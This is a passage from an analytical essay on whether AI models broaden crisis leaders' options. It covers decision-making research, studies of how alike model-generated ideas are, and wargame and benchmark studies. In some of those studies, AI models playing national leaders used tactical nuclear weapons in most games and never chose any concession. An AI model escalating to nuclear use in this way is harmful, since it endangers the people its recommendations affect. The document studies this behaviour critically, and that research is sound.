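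The police study resembles a crisis more than handball does because the officers faced uncertain threats from other people, although, like handball players, they had to act within moments. It also fits the part of Klein's model in which reading a situation well leads to a good action. An adviser might therefore get more from an AI model by asking what the blockade could mean before asking for a list of actions, which would not cover that question.

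### Options that leaders rule out

Leaders also discard options for reasons unrelated to whether they would work. The political scientist Alex Mintz's poliheuristic theory divides a decision into two stages. The leader first drops any option that would hurt her politically, then compares the remaining options more carefully. The first stage is "noncompensatory", meaning that an option's other strengths can't make up for the political harm. If offering the blockading government a fishing agreement would bring down her coalition, she rejects the idea, however likely it is to end the blockade. Brulé applies the theory to American presidents in *Public Attitudes toward the Use of Force and Presidential Crisis Responses* (2006) and argues that public attitudes to force play a key role in whether they choose air strikes, a ground assault, a troop mobilisation or something short of force.

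If the theory is right, a list can give a leader more options to read without leading her to seriously consider more of them. *Decision Making Under Conditions of Uncertainty* (Vedlitz, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment at the US National Defense University that shows how this can happen. Fifty officers and 46 students chose between three technologies for fighting terrorism and a fourth option, doing nothing. Each option had a short assessment and a score on military, economic and political grounds. The officers were very reluctant to do nothing, even when it had the highest scores. They didn't have to think of this option themselves, because it was on the screen with the others. They also looked at less of the information than the students did, and most of them chose sensors for border crossings.

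Mintz (2012), in *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment*, adds that the officers locked on to one alternative and often ignored critical information. He reports that they rated the military considerations as the most important, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which politics comes first. Officers don't run for election, so they may be a poor test of that part of the theory. The choice was about buying equipment, with no adversary waiting for an answer. An officer who distrusts the scores on a screen may have good reasons for preferring to act.

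How far ahead leaders look can affect which options they rule out. In Dvir's *Shifting Horizons* (2021), a dissertation on decisions in international conflict, people first cut a set of policies down to a short list and then chose from it. Dvir argues that those who care more about the distant future keep more options, and more varied ones, because they will accept a worse result now for a better one later. His experiments used online participants, but his argument suggests a practical limit on how much a longer list can help. A leader who expects to lose office next month may reject every option that would take longer to work, however many of them an adviser lists.

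### An option that arrives late

In real crises, new options keep appearing after the discussion has begun. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*, tested whether this affects decisions. Top-ranking US Air Force officers used a computer to make a decision in international politics. In the static version they knew all the alternatives from the start, and in the dynamic version new alternatives appeared while they were deciding.

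The Decision Board software shows a grid with the options along one side and the considerations, such as military or political consequences, along the other. The contents of each cell stay hidden until the user clicks on it, and the program records which cells people open, in what order and how long they take. The order gives clues to their strategy. An officer who reads everything about sanctions before turning to an air strike is examining options one by one, while one who reads the political consequences of every option is probably looking for options to eliminate.

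The officers used a mixture of strategies to reach a decision. Both their strategies and their final choices differed significantly depending on whether the set of options was fixed or growing. This evidence is stronger than most laboratory evidence because the participants were senior officers and the experimenters controlled when the options appeared. It shows that the timing of an option can affect a decision even if its content does not change, but it does not establish that options introduced late are less likely to be chosen.

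Leaders may resist a late option or adopt it too quickly. By then the leader may have a favourite, ministers may have defended their positions and the navy may be loading ships, so the new option has to be clearly better before anyone will reopen the question. But a leader who has ruled out everything except two bad options may seize on a new one without checking it as carefully as she checked the others. An AI model makes late options much more common, since anyone in the meeting can ask it for ten more at any point.

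In the July crisis of 1914, two governments independently found a similar way out, but they found it late. On 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the German emperor Wilhelm II proposed that the Austrians occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then stop. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, suggested something similar the next day. Austria-Hungary did not accept the idea, and by the end of 30 July Russia had ordered general mobilisation. Vienna's refusal supports the view that the main difficulty is getting an option accepted. But the case also supports those who want options sooner, because the same proposal a week earlier would have reached governments that were freer to change course.

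### The cost of ten more options

Staffs used to need time to come up with options, which limited how many reached the leader. The Air Force's tools now write ten in seconds, but somebody still has to find out whether each one is legal, whether the forces exist and what the allies would say. If the leader's meeting lasts three hours and she gives every option an equal share, three options get an hour each and ten get 18 minutes. Three options make 3 pairs to compare, and ten make 45. Nobody works through a list so mechanically, but the alternative is to decide quickly which options to ignore, and the leader can drop a good one without discussion.

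A longer list can also divide a group. *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, by Mintz and Wayne, describes advisers who make poor decisions or seem unable to act. Their term "polythink", the reverse of groupthink, refers to a group whose members hold so many different views that they can't settle on a coherent course. Four more options may not help a cabinet that already has six positions, but they might help one whose members agree too easily. An adviser would therefore benefit from knowing which kind of group she is briefing before she decides how much of the list to share.

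An option also needs a sponsor, someone who will argue for it and take some of the blame if it fails. In Anderson's account of the 1962 meetings, proposals change to meet objections, which requires someone who cares enough to change them. An option far down an AI-generated list has no such sponsor. If a minister says the navy could never do it, the adviser may cross it out, even if a small change would have answered the objection. No experiment appears to have tested whether the same option fares better in a crisis cabinet when it has a sponsor, so this argument rests on how meetings work.

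An AI-generated list could also help when an option has no sponsor because proposing it is dangerous. A minister who suggests a concession, for example, may look weak for years. If an AI lists the concession, the group can discuss it without anyone having proposed it. Rusk's plan to have the UN secretary-general propose the missile trade relied on similar reasoning. But a person must eventually take up the option and persuade the foreign ministry to carry it out.

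Getting the adversary to agree is harder still, and a list of options cannot do that. Levy, in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, explains the political scientist Alexander George's view that a government using threats and limited force has to take account of the adversary's political constraints, worldview and perceptions. The blockading government may want the fishing agreement and still refuse it because accepting would look like a retreat. An AI model can describe such constraints only as well as the available information allows, and governments try to hide them.

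But the leader's advisers could respond to that refusal by looking for another way to make the same offer. They could make it secretly, send it through a neutral state, or announce it as part of a fisheries treaty that was due for renewal anyway. Someone has to think of each of these options, just as Kennedy's advisers had to think of keeping the missile trade secret. This is a serious weakness in the claim that leaders already have enough options. They may have enough general approaches but lack the particular version that both governments can accept, and an adviser who asks only for "possible responses to the blockade" is unlikely to get it.

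## How varied the options written by AI models are

An adviser looking for another way to make the same offer could ask an AI model for fifty more responses to the blockade. The model would write them in a minute or two, but twenty of them might propose convoys. Several studies since 2022 have found that models' answers to open questions are more alike than people's. Researchers disagree about how much more alike they are, and most of their evidence concerns product ideas, metaphors and films, which are very different from foreign policy.

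Similar answers do less harm to one leader than to a whole market. If a thousand companies ask the same model for product ideas and all get the same ten, shoppers have less to choose from. The leader facing the blockade needs only one list, so it hardly matters to her if another government has the same one. She is worse off if her list contains few kinds of option, or if her adviser consults a second model and gets much the same list.

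### Why models repeat themselves

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, argue that this blends knowledge that different people hold separately. A birdwatcher inventing a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows bird migrations, while a software engineer might turn exercise into a game. A model's training text includes writing by both. But the model uses the same combined probabilities in every new session, so it keeps producing the common ideas and seldom produces the birdwatcher's.

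Developers then tune the model towards answers that people rate highly, usually by combining everyone's ratings into a single score, which hides differences in taste. For *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people judged each answer or pair of answers, and they often disagreed about which of two was better. The scoring models used in tuning matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed or liked several answers about equally. A model tuned with such scores could learn to favour one answer when people would have been just as happy with others. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that tuning on human preferences made a model's answers less varied than training it on example answers did.

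The last cause is the way software picks words from the model's probabilities, which depends on a setting called temperature. Suppose the next few words could lead to a convoy with probability 0.6, to sanctions with 0.3 or to talks with 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares each one and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Talks would then come up about one time in fifty instead of one in ten. Raising the temperature above 1 makes unlikely options more likely, but the text often stops making sense.

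A model also predicts each word from everything before it, so after listing three naval operations, it is more likely to list a fourth. Deng and colleagues call this fixation and found it in both models and people.

### How researchers measure variety

The most common method of comparing texts turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two texts from the angle between their embeddings. Unrelated texts score near 0 and identical texts score 1.

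Wording can distort this score. Deng and colleagues describe two people who both suggested eating more fruit but worded it differently, so their suggestions scored only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because it described both in terms of sensors, tracking and a companion app. Since models write more uniformly than people do, the method can make models' ideas seem more similar than they are.

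Researchers can instead sort ideas into kinds and count them, as the Oklahoma researchers did with their tree of parking ideas. A plain count can also mislead. Suppose the adviser's page has eight military options, one on sanctions and one concession. That makes three kinds, but the leader is mostly reading about one. The "effective number" of kinds allows for this. If each kind's share of the list is s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

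exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

Options split evenly between three kinds give 3, and the adviser's page gives about 1.9. The result depends on what counts as a separate kind, for example whether an escort and an airlift are two kinds or one.

A third measure, coverage, is how close the nearest AI idea comes to each idea that people had. A model could score perfectly by reproducing all of those ideas, but it would get no credit for options that a leader's advisers had missed, which would help her most.

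### Product ideas from students and models

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison so far. In 2021, before most people had access to AI models, 50 students on an American MBA course invented products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers randomly selected 200 of the MBA students' ideas. They had GPT-4 write 100 ideas from the same instructions, and another 100 after showing it six successful ideas from earlier courses.

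The researchers scored variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity within a set. The students' ideas scored 0.77 and GPT-4's 0.59, or 0.57 when it had the examples. To check whether the students had just used more varied language, the researchers had a model reword all 400 ideas, and 80 to 90 percent of the gap remained. They also reanalysed data from three other groups' studies, on tasks such as finding unusual uses for an object and inventing businesses that reuse materials. The AI-generated ideas were less varied in every comparison, though the gap ranged from small to very large.

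They then compared sets of 100 ideas from several models. These are some of the results:

| Source of the 100 ideas | Variety | Model released |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 | |
| Four models pooled | 0.763 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 | April 2024 |
| Gemini Pro 2.0 | 0.752 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.682 | June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 | August 2024 |
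| GPT-4 | 0.585 | March 2023 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 | January 2025 |

Most later models did better than GPT-4, but OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the newest, came last because it kept proposing desk organisers. Temperature made a modest difference, with GPT-4o scoring 0.618 at a temperature of 0 and 0.679 at 1.

The pooled set combined 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its variety did not differ significantly from the students'. GPT-4 Turbo alone scored only 0.007 less, so pooling different companies' models added little to the best single model. The gain was larger over the four models' average score, which was about 0.74. An adviser who doesn't know which model is best for the task could therefore use a pool mainly to avoid relying on a poor one.

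Generating more ideas brought GPT-4o slightly closer to matching the students' ideas. The average distance from each student idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 with 100 AI ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, a drop of about an eighth for ten times as many ideas. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.711. The distances were still falling at 1,000 ideas, so a larger pool might come closer. Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, but that is hard to assess without knowing how close a second group of students would have come to the first.

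Fifty people thinking separately are also a high standard for a single model. A leader's few advisers would probably think of a narrower range of options than fifty people, and a model's list might well be more varied than one tired adviser's, but the study did not compare single lists in this way.

None of the models in the table is newer than February 2025, but Deng and colleagues repeated their GPT-4o experiments on fitness products with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results held. Separate sessions still produced less varied ideas than separate people did, even when the researchers sorted ideas by meaning instead of using embeddings. But when the researchers gave the models special instructions, including to write from the viewpoints of varied ordinary people, the models' ideas became more varied than people's.

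### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of requests. They took 100 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. The researchers suggest that the companies may share sources of training data, or train on text that other models wrote, but they could not establish the cause.

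If these figures carry over to crisis options, a second model would add little to an adviser's list. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that it is easy to read too much into them. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which makes them similar even when their ideas differ. Using the original study's answers, they found that pairs expressing different ideas typically had similarity scores of about 0.7, and that 20 to 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Models do seem to repeat ideas, then, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

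Neither study compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. In the original study's best-known example, most models replied that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so many people might have given the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

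One test asked 15 models, including several from 2026, for a metaphor for time, and the river appeared in about 80 percent of the 750 answers. The rest contained 36 other comparisons, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Most of this variety came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all the answers, but 1.9 among those that gave only one metaphor. A leader who asks a model "What should I do?" may therefore get a much more predictable answer than one who asks for a list.

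### Why a longer list may miss the same option

A longer list may not contain more kinds of options, because some kinds rarely appear. Suppose, for illustration, that an unusual kind of response to the blockade, such as letting a neutral country inspect the island's cargo, has a 2 percent chance of appearing each time the adviser asks for one option. If the draws are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in 30 draws is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If its chance in each draw is 0.2 percent, the figure is only about 6 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of seeing it, the adviser would need about 114 draws in the first case and about 1,150 in the second.

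Adding a second model helps if it tends to produce different options. Suppose one model has a 0.2 percent chance of producing the inspection scheme on each draw, and another has a 5 percent chance. Fifteen draws from each would include the scheme at least once about 55 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for 30 draws from the first model alone. If both models have a 0.2 percent chance, splitting the draws between them makes no difference.

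Most advisers would ask for one list rather than ask the same question 30 times, which is probably wise. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write each product idea in a separate session, variety was 0.452, compared with 0.679 when it wrote ideas in long batches. A new session tends to repeat the most likely idea. In a list, the earlier ideas are part of the text the model is continuing, so it can move on to less likely ones. Fixation on earlier ideas works against this, but in that experiment it reduced variety less than starting a new session each time.

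Even a very long list can contain only one kind of option. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish method that generates thousands of possible actions for a single battalion and uses field manuals to estimate how each would turn out. Like the US Air Force's tools, the method starts from a decision to fight, so for the leader facing the blockade, all of these actions are versions of the same option.

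### When an AI agent does the choosing

If a model writes fifty options, somebody has to cut the list to a page, and the adviser may ask an AI agent to do that too. The closest evidence comes from tests in which agents chose films, books and podcasts for people. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had 348 people each pick 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150. The researchers then asked an agent to pick the same number, either with no information about the person or with a summary of their past conversations with ChatGPT.

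The agent without personal information chose items that were about 2.2 standard deviations more popular than those people chose for themselves. But its selections were about 0.3 standard deviations more varied than people's, both in their spread across categories such as comedy and science fiction and in how much the items' descriptions differed. The agent with the personal summary chose less popular items than people did. Its selections were as spread across categories as people's, but more alike in content.

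An earlier test using the Facebook pages that 1,000 people followed had more mixed results. The agent without personal information chose pages that covered a narrower range of topics than a random selection of the pages each person followed, but the personalities of the chosen pages' followers varied slightly more.

In the blockade, a general-purpose agent might produce a shortlist with one well-known option of each kind, such as a convoy, sanctions and an appeal to the United Nations. That would widen the choice for a leader who had considered only convoys, but the inspection scheme would probably be left out. An agent that knew the leader's past decisions might give her five versions of what she usually does. The researchers also found that agents chose more varied items when they picked the whole set together than when they picked one at a time, so the adviser would do better to ask for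 the whole shortlist at once.

Films are a matter of taste, though, and the agents chose from an existing catalogue. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about what options agents would write themselves.

### Unusual options and useful options

An option can be rare because nobody has thought of it or because it is a bad idea. Adding a proposal to sink the island's own ferries as a diversion would make the adviser's list more varied but less useful to the leader.

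In the product study, GPT-4's ideas were less varied than the students' but more appealing to potential buyers. College-age Americans said how likely they would be to buy each product, and the average was 40 percent for the students' ideas, 46 percent for GPT-4's and 49 percent for those GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas. The student ideas least like GPT-4's also tended to get lower ratings. People rated the students' ideas as slightly more novel, but students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above average on both novelty and appeal. This suggests that a fairly repetitive list could still contain the best option.

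Terwiesch and colleagues reason that a bad idea does a company no harm because managers can discard it, but a leader who has only three hours loses time considering bad options. Crisis options are also harder to rate than products. Shoppers can say fairly reliably whether they would buy a folding shoe, but no panel can rate whether a hostile government would accept an inspection scheme. An option may end the blockade even if voters dislike it at first.

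Research on business strategy is a little closer to a leader's decisions. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave models seven common dilemmas, such as whether to compete by being different or sell a standard product. The models mostly favoured the fashionable option, such as being different or planning for the long term, whatever the company's circumstances. If they treated crises the same way, a leader facing a bluff and one facing an invasion could receive similar advice.

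Some recent studies use policy questions, but they test how models choose among proposals or explain their choices. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared models with Chileans who were choosing between policy proposals from a set of 90. The models matched people's choices 51 to 61 percent of the time. Random choice would match 50 percent, and a simple prediction from each proposal's popularity did better than the models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) found that every model's explanations in simulated geopolitical crises leaned towards cooperation and shared rules, differing mainly in degree. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) found more disagreement. Its models made different choices from one another and sometimes changed their own when asked the same question again, which counts against the idea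 that all models would give a leader the same list. It recommends that future studies collect experts' answers to the same scenarios and let models respond in their own words.

No published study appears to have compared the range of workable options that diplomats and AI models propose in a crisis. Researchers could test this directly by giving both groups the same blockade scenario, having people who don't know the source sort every option into kinds, and counting the workable kinds that each list contained and the others lacked.

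## Whether AI models propose or choose concessions in crises

The leader facing the blockade would gain a lot from a list that included an offer, such as fishing rights in exchange for letting ships through. An AI model could suggest an offer that her ministers would be afraid to propose, but only if models suggest offers at all.

A concession gives the other side something, so it is different from just using less force. For example, escorting a convoy through a blockade with one frigate instead of six lowers the risk of a battle, but it gives the blockading government no reason to lift the blockade. Researchers often count both concessions and reduced force as de-escalation, so a model can look peaceable in their results without ever offering a concession.

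### Choosing a move and writing a list

In the best-known tests, a model picks from a list of actions that researchers wrote. An adviser needs the model to write the list for a person to choose from.

Testing which response a model chooses can understate or overstate its tendency to propose concessions. Suppose a model always picks sanctions when asked for its single best response, but would rank an offer of fishing rights fifth. A test that records only its choice would never show the offer, however often researchers repeated the question, while a list of ten options would include it every time. If researchers instead provide a menu that includes "offer a concession", the model can select an option that it might never have proposed without the menu.

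Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for tests in which models choose from a preset list of actions. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries, each choosing from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Most models escalated, some drifted into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts', and they shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the findings are now mostly of historical interest.

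### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, included concessions among the options given to AI models and recorded whether they chose them. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

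On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's action first.

The menu had 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. Eight were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint through a ceasefire proposal and five kinds of pullback to complete surrender. A ninth action returned all forces to where they had been before the crisis. The 21 actions above it were 11 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war and ten nuclear steps from hinting at nuclear use to destroying the enemy's capital. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their numerical scores.

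At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and aimed at military targets, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games, so some of the other nuclear use may also have been unintended.

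No model chose any of the eight conceding actions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took, chosen 45 times out of about 650, was to return its forces to their starting positions. The models backed off only by using less force.

The result is striking, but the sample is small. If models conceded in one game out of ten, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of seeing no concession in 21 games. Treating the 650 choices, rather than the 21 games, as the sample would make the result look more certain than it is, because choices within a game depend on one another.

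GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines were also more desperate, so he cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Still, it should worry advisers that telling a model the leader's meeting starts in three hours might change its list of options.

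### How Payne's game treated a concession

The rules gave models little reason to concede. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher step on the ladder gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A side that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would therefore lose territory. Models were not given the formula, but they were given the territory figures and cited them in their reasoning.

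The briefings also discouraged concessions. According to one, backing down would set off "a cascade of defections" among allies, and according to another, hesitation meant annihilation. In the briefing for a scenario about a declining power, defeat "would signal terminal decline". Claude, playing that power, used the same phrase about looking weak in its reasoning. When a model repeats its instructions this closely, it is hard to tell whether it tends to avoid concessions in general.

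Players also had no way to make a deal. All eight conceding actions were one-sided, so a player could not offer a concession on condition that the opponent gave something back, as in the secret missile trade of 1962. The game ended only when one side won enough territory or surrendered, both sides launched everything, or the turns ran out.

The models Payne tested rejected surrender and unilateral retreat in games that punished both. Many human players might do the same, and Payne had no human group to compare them with. The lack of concessions is therefore weaker evidence about AI option lists than it first appears.

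### Games with no menu and no set goal

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the same escalation when they ran a wargame with AI players. In the game, a long and bitter border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, turned into a military crisis. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves.

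*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the two countries avoided war in the first version of the game, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The analysts then raised the stakes by giving Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

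League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also note at least two differences between their game and Payne's, and they can't tell which one mattered. Their players had no specified goal in the first two versions, and the players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu. League and Dawson don't name the model or describe the ways out it found, which could have been concessions or just decisions to stop advancing.

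Their own third version does give some reason to suspect the goal. If the players still wrote their moves freely, as the article implies, then free writing did not prevent nuclear use once Red had something to win. No version had a menu but no goal, which would show whether a menu alone can cause escalation. League and Dawson propose to fill this gap with an experiment that uses one model and one scenario, and varies both the goal and the way players enter their moves. They estimate that it would take a few hundred runs.

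If the model's goal turns out to matter, an adviser's wording could matter too. Unlike "How could this end?", the question "How do we break the blockade?" gives the model something to win, much as League and Dawson's instruction did for Red.

League and Dawson also describe a series of Napoleonic wargames in which the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. They think this suggests that the model was repeating history instead of reasoning about its position. A leader might then get a list that suits an older crisis better than her own. But repeating history would not always lead to war, since a model that treated the blockade as another Cuban missile crisis might suggest a secret trade.

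### Three explanations for the escalation

One explanation is the models' training text. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that published work on nuclear strategy concentrates on threats, commitment and resolve, and covers much less about calming a war down or accepting a defeat. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence works only if adversaries believe a threat. Official statements therefore exaggerate how willing a state is to use nuclear weapons, while officials mostly express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn a version of leaders' thinking that is more warlike than the real one.

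Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible account but don't test it. A model will also have learned from other public writing, including peace agreements, diplomatic memoirs and the transcripts of Kennedy's meetings. Their argument is strongest for nuclear crises, where the specialist literature is narrow and no nuclear war between states has ever happened. It may apply less to blockades, since historians have written a great deal about how they ended.

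Another possible explanation lies in particular models and how developers tune them. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. He also suspects that tuning on human ratings made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline meant that restraint would lead to defeat. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as saying that tuning produces escalation, but he mostly argues that it produces restraint.

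League and Dawson suspect the structure of the game. Payne's results give this some support, because GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario changed.

The structure can't explain everything, though. In Payne's scenario about allies testing a leader's resolve, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond hinting that they might use nuclear weapons. The rules and the briefing were the same, so the difference must come largely from the models. Rivera and colleagues' tests also suggest this, because a version of GPT-4 without the usual tuning tended to act more violently than the tuned version, even though both had learned from much the same text.

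The lack of concessions was common to all three of Payne's models, so it needs a different explanation from the nuclear use. Even the copy of GPT-5.2 that steadily lost territory for 40 turns neither escalated sharply nor offered anything. A shared cause is more likely, either the game the models played or the kind of text they learned from. League and Dawson's experiment could distinguish between these causes if the researchers counted offers as well as attacks.

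### What a fixed menu leaves out

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, has no scoring or opponent. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave each version of each scenario to eight models five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model recommended one of five actions: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

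Models recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of these answers. That figure isn't directly comparable to Payne's 95 percent, which is a share of games. An average game in Payne's study contained about 31 choices. If a player had an independent 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each choice, nearly half of the games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably reflects the difference between a single question and a long contest. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain all of it.

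The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The researchers inserted different countries into otherwise identical scenarios and measured how often models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use:

| Country advised | Average of eight models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 6% (Llama) | 13% (GLM) |
| China | 12% | 6% (ERNIE) | 20% (GLM) |
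| Russia | 17% | 11% (Llama) | 28% (GLM) |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% (ERNIE) | 35% (GLM) |
| North Korea | 31% | 14% (Claude) | 55% (GLM) |

In an earlier CSIS benchmark on foreign policy in general, recommendations also varied with the model and the country. Some of this variation may be sensible. Pakistan, for example, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a good adviser to its government would know that. But the variation could also mean that a model bases its advice on a country's reputation instead of the situation its leader faces.

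All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The least consistent model, DeepSeek, was also one of the quickest to recommend nuclear options. An adviser who asks the same question twice could easily get two different recommendations.

None of the five actions was a concession. "No escalation" covers both doing nothing and offering a treaty, so the escalation results can't show whether models favour offers. The arms control questions are more relevant, since they were about whether a state should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM recommended against cooperating in 72 percent of answers and Gemini in 69 percent, while GPT-5.2 and ERNIE favoured cooperation slightly more often than not.

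The researchers then added "None of the above" to 17 questions from across the study and asked any model that chose it to write its own recommendation. Models chose it in 40 of 136 responses. They did so in 19 percent of responses about escalation, mostly to combine several of the listed measures. They chose it far more often on arms control, in 14 of 24 responses, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

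Payne's menu had no option for bargains such as conditional cooperation. When the only choices were to cooperate or refuse, a model that would have offered terms had to be recorded as doing one or the other. The researchers acknowledge that their menus also lacked private messages to an adversary and consultation with allies. The missile trade depended on a private message, so a test using such menus could miss the options that matter most.

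The test was small, with only three arms control questions, and the models had seen the fixed options before they wrote their own. The wording of "None of the above" also invited them to object. When two experts compared the 40 written answers with the menu, they matched most of them to a listed option. At least one expert matched 28 of the 40 to the answer that the same model usually gave. So for many questions, letting the models write their own answers added conditions and combinations more than new directions.

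A conciliatory tone doesn't show that a model will choose concessions either. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, the models explained their choices in cooperative terms, but all six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students who played the same simulations also chose more severe actions in the second round. An adviser who skims a list for its tone could easily mistake a coercive option for a mild one.

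### When GPT-4 wrote the recommendations

An exercise at George Mason University was closer to the adviser's page, because the model had to write recommendations for a government. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the exercise, a game played in December 2023 about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-authored both 2024 studies with menus, wrote the original scenario. In it, an American destroyer breaks down near Taiwan, Chinese vessels surround it, and China then blocks trade routes and demands that the United States leave the region.

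Nine people played senior American officials. Separately, GPT-4 played the same nine officials and wrote their joint recommendations. The organisers gave it the scenario and instructions but no special training. Members of their staff played China and responded to each team over three turns of about 40 minutes.

GPT-4 was more cautious than the human team. The team authorised lethal force to reach the destroyer, ordered cyber attacks, planned to escort merchant ships through the strait and imposed heavy sanctions. GPT-4 told the navy to avoid offensive action, sought high-level talks, and recommended limited trade restrictions and sanctions only on military commanders. Lamparth and colleagues found the reverse, although the people in this game may have been unusually bold.

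It also listed things the human players had missed, including plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, a campaign to win public support, and a response to Chinese propaganda. The players said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. That would have widened their choice by the definition used here. But people who have just heard a good idea may overestimate how readily they would have adopted it during a crisis.

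GPT-4's list had gaps too. It left out naval escorts for merchant ships, the most obvious military response to a blockade, even though China was blocking the trade routes. The human team thought of escorts because its members remembered the American ones in the Persian Gulf during the 1980s.

None of its recommendations offered China anything either. It could have proposed moving the aircraft carriers back if China reopened the trade routes, or delaying arms deliveries to Taiwan. It wrote of "high-level diplomatic engagement" but didn't say what American diplomats would offer. The human team also made no offer, though it privately decided not to fight for two small Taiwanese islands. Both teams filled in a survey with 21 possible actions, and "Diplomacy" was the only one that could have included an offer, so the organisers' list may have influenced what both teams wrote.

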